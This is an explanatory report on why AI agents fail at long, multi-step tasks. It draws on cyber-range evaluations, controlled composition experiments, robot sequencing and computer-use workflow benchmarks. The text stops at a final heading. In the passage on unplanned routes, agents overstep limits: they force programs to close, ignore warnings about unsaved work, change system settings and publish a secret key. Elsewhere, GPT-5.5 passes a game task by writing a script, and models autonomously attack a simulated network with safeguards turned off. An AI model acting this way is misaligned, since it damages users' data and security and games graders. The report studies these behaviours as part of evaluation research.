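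The isolated challenges are not the steps of the exercises, so these figures do not measure a composition gap. If the model succeeded at each of the 32 steps 73% of the time, the product rule would predict one completion in about 24,000 attempts. A 30% completion rate corresponds to an average of 96% per step, so either most of the steps are much easier for the model than an expert-level challenge, or the model can recover from failures.

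Even very high scores on long isolated challenges did not guarantee success on the exercises. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, Mythos Preview passed every attempt at all six challenges that take a person more than eight hours. A newer version of the model completed the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the seven-step exercise in 3 of 10, so the exercise with fewer steps was no easier. These rates are rough because there were only ten attempts, and 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

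A small token budget can also make a model look worse at long tasks than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI's standard limit for isolated challenges is 2.5 million, which is enough for many short tasks but not for this exercise. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for the exercises, and results were still improving at that limit, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a larger budget.

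Isolated challenges can also rank models differently from multi-step exercises. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated challenges. On the 32-step exercise, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled, and on average it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or struggled to sustain a long plan. AISI considers the exercises weaker evidence for comparing models because it has far fewer of them than isolated challenges.

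The latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed a harder exercise, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route that AISI planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes.

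AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the simulated network had no security team, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show how often it would succeed against a defended network. The models also found routes that AISI had not planned. This shows a limit of the milestone method, since evaluators could not have listed the milestones on those routes beforehand.

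## Why agents fail at joined steps they can do separately

As a task gets longer, the agent has more to read and plan, and its later steps depend on more earlier work. Any of these could explain a composition gap. To separate these causes, researchers have varied as few of them as possible at a time, mostly in experiments with invented puzzles and robots, which are easier to control than office software.

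### Following a plan that someone else supplies

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do next or because it makes mistakes while carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues tested only the second possibility. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. For example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57, and adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) on the next turn makes −39. The task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

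With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that were equally good at a single turn.

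The models were also almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing other operations. Separate tests of lookup and addition would have missed this weakness.

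Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can do far more steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words 2025 models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's about 99.8%, so a single-step test with 100 trials could hardly tell them apart.

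### Mistakes left in the context

In the runs with many turns, Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy on each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Even with this scoring, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

The growing length of the conversation could explain this, and so could the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had an effect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the conversation was just as long.

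Larger models solved only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this drop after errors self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a series of wrong totals makes another more likely.

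Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded right answers, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the problem.

Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself. Deleting old turns worked better, because this task needs only the latest total. In the invoice job, deleting old turns could remove the instruction to use the total before tax.

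### Models that have seen only short tasks

Training can also limit how many steps a model can join. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in an invented world of recipes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The agent starts with a list of materials, some of them useless, and must combine materials one step at a time to make a target item. Short tasks need one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

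The table gives the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts, after training on different mixtures of examples.

| Training examples | Short tasks | Middle-length tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short and 5% of the middle-length ones | 94% | 52% | 1% |
| Short and half of the middle-length ones | 94% | 55% | 1% |
| Short, all middle-length and 5% of the long ones | 91% | 47% | 11% |
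| Short, all middle-length and half of the long ones | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The success rate in the first row is far below what the product rule predicts. In single attempts, the model trained on short tasks solved 90% of them but only 0.4% of middle-length tasks. If the short tasks average three steps, the model succeeds on about 96.5% of steps, which implies 78% success on seven-step tasks.

A model trained on tasks of up to five steps failed on longer ones. Men and colleagues conclude that atomic skills are not enough for long tasks, but the model had already learned to join steps in training. It may have failed because it had learned that tasks always end within five steps.

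A few longer examples helped a lot with middle-length tasks but much less with long ones. Skill at middle-length tasks also did little to help the model with long tasks. Even after training on all the middle-length examples, it solved under 3% of the long tasks.

The exact figures may not be reliable. Adding 5% of the long examples to all the short and middle-length ones cut the single-attempt success rate on middle-length tasks from 88% to 42%, but adding half of the long examples left it at 88%. There is no obvious reason for a few long examples to do so much harm, so the results may vary a lot between training runs.

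The study also compared models that output only their next action with models that first listed the materials each item needs. Listing them raised single-attempt success by 9 points on short tasks and by 46 points on long ones. A test with only short tasks would have underestimated the benefit on long ones.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply 25 functions that change a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model couldn't guess what they did. If one function reverses a word and another removes its vowels, applying them in that order to "table" gives "elbat" and then "lbt".

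The model then had a second stage of training. One method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for each right answer. The other was imitation, in which it learns from written solutions with the right answer. The tests used combinations of functions that did not appear in that stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
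| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | Under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | About 30% |

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. The product rule therefore predicts 81% for pairs and 73% for triples, but the model scored more than 50 points lower on pairs and about 70 points lower on triples. Reinforcement learning on pairs removed much of this composition gap and raised success on combinations of four functions from 1% to 15%. After this training, 55% of the model's failures came from getting a single function wrong, and it was much less likely to ignore or misread how the functions fitted together.

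The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown operations but had practised combining only the string functions solved 35% of three-operation Countdown problems.

Both studies found that models needed examples of combined tasks, not only practice on the parts. Training on pairs helped Yuan and colleagues' model with triples, but training on middle-length tasks barely helped Men and colleagues' models with long ones. The training method may explain the difference, because Men and colleagues' models learned by imitation, which also worked poorly for Yuan and colleagues. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the training method was the cause.

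Other studies also mostly find that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often raised success on each above 69%, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the model no reason to learn to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

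Researchers agree less on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. The model improved substantially if it had first been trained on written solutions to two-part chains. Without that training it didn't improve, even though it could already solve the individual problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

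The difficulty of the starting tasks may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, so it would have received some rewards. A model that begins with chains of three or more may almost never get a right answer, so it would have little to learn from.

Two combined tasks with the same parts can also differ in difficulty because of their structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) grouped Countdown solutions by how their operations fit together. Models learned solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before they learned ones that form a long chain.

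### Handing over from one robot skill to the next

A step can also fail because the previous step left things in an unsuitable state. This is easy to observe in robots because researchers can record exactly where an arm stops. In *AtomBridge*, Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied robots that do laboratory work, such as opening a machine that heats samples and then placing a plate in it. Two models, π0 and π0.5, turned camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Both models had learned from 100 demonstrations of each separate task.

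When the robot did the tasks in sequence without a reset, it passed the first one in 16 to 20 of 20 runs but never passed the second. This happened with both models on all six sequences tested in simulation. Pang and colleagues explain that the arm often finished one task in a position from which the model had never learned to start the next.

AtomBridge adds a movement between tasks without retraining the robot's model. It detects when a task is finished and finds a suitable starting position in a demonstration of the next one. A language model then writes code to move the arm there. The researchers also tried ordinary motion planning, which moved the arm to a randomly chosen starting position from the demonstrations.

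| Method | Full sequences completed in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| No added movement | 0 in all 12 settings |
| Ordinary motion planning | 0 in all 12 settings |
| AtomBridge | 2 to 14 in 11 settings, 0 in the other |

On a real robot, AtomBridge completed a five-task sequence in four of ten runs, while no runs succeeded without it. The robot's model was the same in both cases, so missing skills can't explain all the failures without AtomBridge.

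A better handover still didn't guarantee success. In one sequence, π0 failed the fourth task in all 20 runs even with AtomBridge. On the eight-task sequences, the best result was 5 successes in 20 runs. Failures can also cluster. In the best result overall, 14 successes in 20 runs, the robot passed each of the first three tasks in every run and each of the last two in 14 runs. Multiplying these rates gives 49%, but the robot completed 70% of the sequences because the same six runs failed both of the last tasks.

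### Giving the robot one instruction at a time

*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a coordinator called Orchestra. A language model splits the full instruction into subtasks, and other models find the relevant objects and judge when each subtask is finished. The robot's own model receives only the current subtask.

The tests covered five kinds of work, with sequences of 6 to 18 subtasks. The basic π0.5 model passed 85% of the subtasks when it did them separately, but when it was given the whole instruction at once, it completed an average of 0.93 subtasks in a row. That average rose to 3.60 with Orchestra and to 2.99 with a different coordinator.

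The improvement was especially clear when the robot had to swap blocks. It passed 98% of separate subtasks, but only about 53% of the subtasks it attempted in a sequence. Orchestra raised this to 86%. These success rates are per subtask, not per sequence. If every subtask had an 86% chance of success, the robot would complete all 14 only 12% of the time.

At a 98% success rate per subtask, the product rule predicts that the robot would complete about 12 of the 14 subtasks in a row on average. It completed about one without Orchestra and more than six with it, so coordination closed roughly half of the gap between the original result and the prediction.

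The robot's model may have failed partly because it had never seen such long instructions, but that can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues tested this with an improved version of the model, which also received recent camera frames and the locations of relevant objects. With Orchestra, it completed 7.35 subtasks in a row across the five kinds of work. Without Orchestra, it completed only 1.50, even after training on full instructions and long demonstrations.

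When the simulator told the robot exactly when each subtask was finished, the average rose only from 7.35 to 7.37. On sequences of ten pickups, the robot still completed just 2.20 in a row because it often failed to grasp the object in time, a lack of skill that better coordination can't fix.

### From toy worlds and robots to software agents

The running-total experiment is harder in one way than most office work, because the models could not use tools. A software agent can keep a total in a spreadsheet and add to it with a formula, so the lengths that Sinha and colleagues measured are weak evidence of how long an office job an agent can do.

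The effect of earlier mistakes may carry over better to agent tasks. From published notes on failed agent runs, Sinha and colleagues estimated that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based simulation of household tasks). But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. Nobody reran these tasks without the mistakes, so the cause is uncertain. The Qwen3 results also suggest that reasoning models may be less affected by earlier mistakes.

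The training results are harder to apply to commercial models. Men and colleagues trained their models only on recipes, whereas commercial models learn from huge amounts of text and code, including many long procedures. A commercial model is therefore unlikely to fail every task above a certain length just because its latest training used short ones. Some software skills may also be easy to combine. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a trained model solved 60–70% of programming problems with new combinations of skills, such as simulating both a moving box and gravity. According to the paper, this is because a program can often merge existing pieces of code without any new reasoning.

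Handover problems also occur in software but are probably less severe. A software agent can usually search for a misplaced file, whereas the laboratory robot could not recover from an unfamiliar arm position. The effect can still be large when the earlier work is poor, as it was with GPT-3.5's first milestone in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

Of the robot findings, the benefit of coordination has the closest parallel in software. In ChainWorld, GPT-5.5 and two other models also completed more chains when given one task at a time, although more lenient grading may explain some of the gain. The robots gained much more from coordination than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because their models had learned only short movements and could not plan a sequence themselves.

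## Benchmarks of complete workflows compared with short-task benchmarks

Complete workflows resemble the jobs people want done more closely than invented puzzles or robot sequences do, and agents do much worse on them than on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes. Its best completion rate was 20.6% on the 108 workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, which typically take a person 1.6 hours.

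The 63-point drop could mean that the agent can do the individual steps but can't combine them. The two benchmarks also differ in software, scoring and step limits, and each difference could account for part of the drop.

### How the workflows were built

Trained annotators created about 90% of the workflows. They learned the software from tutorials and found realistic jobs in online discussions and their own work. They avoided tasks made long only by repeating one job or joining unrelated ones, as ChainWorld does.

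The reimbursement claim mentioned at the beginning shows how the steps depend on each other. In one run of 493 steps, the agent read the account codes in a policy document at step 9 but didn't start the new expense form until about step 290. In between, it collected receipts from an inbox, found an employee number in an old report, and checked the receipts against bank charges. It submitted the claim with a few wrong details and missing images, and received a partial score of 76%.

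Some workflows change while the agent is working. In a purchase-order task, new chat messages change the budget and the approval rules. Other tasks leave out a fact the agent needs, so it has to ask a simulated user, a language model given only certain information about the task.

### Completion by human working time

Two annotators estimated how long each workflow would take a skilled person, using ranges such as 10 to 30 minutes. The table gives completion rates for four models but does not include Opus 4.8.

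| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 min | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model completed any of the 17 longest workflows. This doesn't prove that they can't, since an agent with a 10% chance of completing each one would still fail all 17 about one time in six.

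The first row is more surprising. According to R&D World (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 78.7% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified but completed 24% of the workflows that take under 45 minutes. Its completion rate was seven points lower on workflows of roughly two hours. The drop between the two benchmarks is therefore much larger than the drop between short and medium workflows. Length may explain some of the difference between benchmarks, because even the shorter workflows take much more than two minutes, but the kind of work probably matters too.

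How much length alone should lower the completion rate depends on how we measure length. A typical workflow takes a person 48 times as long as a typical task in the original OSWorld. If it were like doing 48 of those tasks in a row, the product rule would give Claude Opus 4.8 a completion rate of 0.835⁴⁸ = 0.02%. But a workflow takes the agent only about six times as many steps (190 compared with about 30), which gives a predicted rate of 32%.

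The actual completion rate in the runs that averaged 190 steps was 18.5%, far better than the first prediction and clearly worse than the second. The second prediction is also rough, because the 30-step average isn't specific to Opus 4.8. Peng and colleagues' warning applies here, since the actual rate is above or below the prediction depending on which of two reasonable ways is used to divide the same work.

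### Workflows that are easy for people

*OSWorld 2.0* also compares human time with difficulty for agents. A workflow counts as easy if five models averaged a partial score above 70% on it, and as hard if they averaged below 30%.

| Difficulty for people | Tasks | Share that were hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 min) | 9 | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 min to 2 hours) | 61 | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 38 | 76.3% |

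The paper gives only percentages for these groups, but the task counts in the table are the only ones that match those percentages and add up to 108. Longer workflows were more often hard for agents. However, only 11.1% of the workflows that were easy for people were also easy for agents. The paper takes this as a sign that time horizons measured on software tasks transfer only partly to general computer use.

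That 11.1% is one workflow out of nine. The five-model average also seems to include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, whose overall partial scores were about 22%. If three strong models completed a workflow and two weak ones scored 20% on it, the average would be 68%, and the workflow would count as medium. The figure is therefore weak evidence that work that is easy for people is hard for the best agents.

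Some individual cases are more convincing. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without much thought and loses almost no time. An agent decides where to click from a screenshot, and the advertisement has moved by the time it clicks, which can stop the agent completely.

### Handled, blocked and untested challenges

Each workflow has tags for the challenges it contains, such as conflicting information or a tutorial that the agent has to follow. A low score on workflows with a certain tag doesn't show that the challenge caused the failures, because the agent may have failed before reaching it. The researchers therefore read the runs of three models and gave each challenge one of three labels:

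- Handled means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it. In a visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate was for too little money, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the form.
- Blocked means that the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it. In the purchase-order task, MiniMax M3 missed an approval that arrived late and changed a row that it should have left alone.
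- Untested means that the agent never faced the challenge. GPT-5.5 got a passing score in a browser game by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. It passed without showing whether it could react to a moving picture by itself.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from these labels that agents are weakest when they must find and track hidden state, meaning facts about the task that the instruction doesn't give. The ordinary partial scores don't show this weakness. The first four rows of the table list the challenges that involve hidden state.

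| Challenge | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Infer unstated information | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Resolve conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| React to changes midway | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Position things precisely | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Follow a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |

Both models had an overall partial score of about 49%, so they did roughly as well as usual on the hidden-state workflows and worse on those with tutorials. These scores don't refute the conclusion, because the tags overlap and a workflow with hidden state may be easier in other ways. But they do mean that the conclusion depends on judgments about why each run failed.

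The evidence that agents don't check their work is more direct. In 75–83% of each model's runs, the agent stopped with important work unfinished or without properly checking the result. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of each model's activity.

Poor checking and planning also cause failures on short tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified 122 genuine failures on five older benchmarks, including OSWorld. The main cause was poor checking or ignored feedback in 39% of cases, poor planning in 35%, and errors such as clicking the wrong thing in only 14%. In one failed run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times although nothing on the screen changed. The annotators agreed only moderately on causes, so the percentages are approximate. Long workflows may often expose weaknesses that agents already have on short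 tasks, by giving those weaknesses more chances to cause a failure.

### Different content as well as length

The original OSWorld mostly uses common programs such as a browser, an email program and an office suite. *OSWorld 2.0* adds specialised software for work such as video editing, music notation and scientific plotting. A workflow can therefore be hard because the agent is unfamiliar with that kind of work.

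In one example, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, an engineering design program, from a technical drawing. One run took 202 steps, nearly all in FreeCAD, and scored 35%. The agents generally produced plausible-looking brackets with the wrong dimensions. A short test of reading technical drawings might have revealed the same weakness, so this failure is weak evidence about the effect of task length.

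The purchase-order task is better evidence that agents have trouble coordinating the steps of a whole job. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval in the chat. Agents that can read a chat message and fill in a row may still fail to use the message to revise a decision they have already made.

Researchers could separate the effects of content and length by dividing each workflow into parts and letting the agent start each part from a correct intermediate result. If the agent passed the parts but failed the whole workflow, unfamiliar software could not be the main explanation. *OSWorld 2.0* does not include this comparison, so the 63-point drop does not measure the composition gap.

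### Agents that run out of steps

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 long tasks on the live internet. The researchers based some tasks on the browsing histories of 248 people, who described what they had been doing. A language model combined related activities into longer tasks, and people checked the results. Other tasks came from the researchers or from a model that had seen human-written examples. One easy task combines finding a recipe, checking whether a pot comes in light green, and finding a video about a dishwasher part.

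An average task has about six requirements, and the agent completes it only if it meets all of them. The difficulty level depends on the number of planned steps and websites. With a limit of 100 steps, the completion rates were:

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46 tasks) | Hard (109 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
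| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

Opus 4.6 completed nearly every easy task and hardly any of the hard ones, but the 100-step limit may be a large part of the reason. It used all 100 steps on 39% of tasks, or about 78, and failed 111 tasks in total. If it failed every task on which it reached the limit, the benchmark cut short 70% of its failed runs. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with game dates, travel, accommodation and food, and the limit allows about three steps per stadium.

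When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit to 200 steps, Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks, but Qwen 3.5 did not. The shorter limit had therefore stopped the stronger model before it could finish some tasks it was able to do, while the weaker model was failing for other reasons.

A higher step limit doesn't help an agent that stops too soon. In four of the seven runs where GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then ended the task after a few steps. Opus 4.6 more often had the opposite problem. In six of its 12 zero-score runs, it gathered information until it ran out of steps and never produced the document the user asked for. With more steps, it might have finished or might have continued its research.

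A model generated 80 of the 109 hard tasks from examples, while most of the easier tasks came from people's browsing. Part of the drop between levels may therefore reflect how the researchers made the tasks.

The step limit can also change how two models compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 39.8% with a smaller limit and 49.1% with a limit of 500 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% with both limits, so it leads by about ten points with the smaller limit but is nearly equal to Opus 4.7 at 500 steps. GPT-5.5 sends several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 sent one at a time in these runs, so the same limit allowed GPT-5.5 to do more.

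Token limits have a similar effect, as AISI found with its 32-step network exercise. If a benchmark gives short and long tasks the same budget, an agent that runs out of resources can look as if it is unable to combine steps.

Some limit is still reasonable, because users pay for the extra work. A 100-step run in Odysseys took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost $2.50. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per workflow and GPT-5.5 about $26. Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens and had a partial score only five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of the workflows, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. It may have used most of the extra tokens to finish workflows that GPT-5.5 left nearly done, though the models also differ in other ways.

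### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports official results from WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that require both a graphical interface and a command line.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
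| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Each model did best in the harness made by its own developer. Opus 4.7 completed almost three times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, but the result was reversed in OpenAI's Codex CLI. A low completion rate on long tasks can therefore result from running a model in an unsuitable harness.

Newer models' scores also depend on the harness. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra as passing 15.8% of the tasks in MBABench 2.0 in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The benchmark has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet, so Astra passed 16 tasks in Codex and eight in ChatGPT.

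Ma and colleagues designed a harness specifically for long jobs. It divides the work among three roles, all of which can use the same model:

1. A manager keeps a list of what the task requires and what is already done, and chooses the next subtask.
2. An executor does that subtask without seeing the full history of earlier ones.
3. An auditor inspects the result without changing it and reports what is complete.

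The manager marks something as done only if the auditor has confirmed it. In ordinary harnesses, the agent does the work and evaluates it in the same growing conversation, so wrongly marking a step as finished can affect everything that follows.

On WeaveBench, the new harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%, with Claude Code used for the individual subtasks in both cases. In a task to analyse video traffic on a network, the agent using Claude Code alone kept returning to an unresponsive window for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the harness's manager recorded what was still missing, later executors collected it, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

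This is better evidence of a composition problem than the gap between OSWorld and its successor, because the model and tasks stayed the same. Many of the failures that the harness removed can't have been due to missing skills, since it didn't add any to the model. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it raised success from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

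The improvement on *OSWorld 2.0* was smaller in absolute terms. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine of 108 workflows, up from three, and used 3.6 times as many output tokens. On a subset of 34 workflows, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12, up from seven. Here the harness also added a command-line executor, so better organisation may not be the only cause. The model still failed most of the workflows, many of which need visual or specialist skills that a better harness can't supply.

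### Unplanned routes through a workflow

Long tasks also reveal useful abilities. In Odysseys, when a website blocked access, Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for an old copy in an internet archive, and in one case recovered a class schedule that way. In 23 runs, when a product page didn't load properly, GPT-5.4 opened the page's source code and found details such as sizes and stock there. An agent told to click a given button has no reason to try anything like this.

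The same resourcefulness can cause harm. In about a third of 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent bypassed the normal interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing programs to close. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents. Another published a software project with a secret key still in it. A grader that checks only for the requested result could pass both runs. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore has separate safety checks in some workflows for problems such as leaked passwords and damaged files.

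### Scoring errors and the number of checks

An agent that completes a whole workflow correctly will still fail if the grader wrongly rejects a single checkpoint. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct checkpoints, independently of each other. A correct run then passes 99% of the time with one checkpoint but only 76% (0.99²⁷) with 27, although its average partial score is still 99%. Scoring errors could therefore make agents look worse at long tasks and widen the gap between completion rates and partial scores.

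An automatic judge's errors on different requirements may not be independent. Jang and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with people's on 120 runs. The judge accepted 96% of the individual requirements that people accepted. With six requirements per task and independent errors, it would accept only 0.96⁶ = 78% of the tasks that people considered complete, but it accepted 97% of them. Most of its wrong rejections must have been in runs that had failed another requirement, so more checks did not make the completion rate less accurate.

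Ordinary programs grade most checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*, and language models decide only 11.5% of the total score. In a validation test, the model that served as judge agreed with people on 98.5% of its checkpoints. The programs can also be wrong. Opus 4.7 handled the visa application well and lost points only because the grader did not recognise an equivalent form of an answer.

Nobody knows how common such errors are in the benchmark as a whole. Depending on the model, annotators marked a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the grader or environment recorded in 31–43% of runs. This label covers suspected problems as well as confirmed ones. It also overlaps with real mistakes, since the final result did not meet the exact requirements in 84–95% of runs.

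The audit by Dong and colleagues gives a better idea of the error rate on short tasks. They reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the grader had rejected a valid result. In the others, the task was impossible. One task, for example, asked for the battery level of a simulated computer with no battery. Of the 57 verdicts on OSWorld runs, ten (17.5%) were wrong.

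If 17.5% of the recorded failures on each benchmark were actually successes, Claude Opus 4.8's score would rise from 83.5% to 86% on the short tasks and from 20.6% to 35% on the workflows, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 52. This calculation is only illustrative, because the audit covered other agents and did not look for runs that the graders had wrongly passed. But it suggests that scoring errors would have to be far more common on workflows than on short tasks to explain most of the gap.

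### Results for newer models

Short tasks now do little to separate the leading models. R&D World lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, less than two points above Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is wider on *OSWorld 2.0*, where Steel.dev gives the two models partial scores of 66.1% and 55.7%. The best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2% by August, which leaves little room for improvement, especially if some of the remaining failures are scoring errors.

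Completion rates on workflows have risen quickly since June. In runs by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the workflows and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3%. The 41.7% mentioned earlier for Claude Fable 5.1 is higher but not directly comparable.

Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a partial score of 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These results cover an offline subset of the workflows, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

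Steel.dev lists no *OSWorld 2.0* results for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another benchmark of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI reports scores of 46.9% and 47.5% for them. The best agents still fail about half of the workflows in a demanding test.

If scores on single-action and whole-workflow tests rise together, that doesn't establish that one gain caused the other. According to MindStudio, GPT-6 Astra found the right place to click 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot Pro, up from 76.9% for its predecessor. Its score on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step automation, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. More accurate clicking may have contributed to the AutomationBench gain, but the new model may also plan better, and these scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

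### Agents in real use

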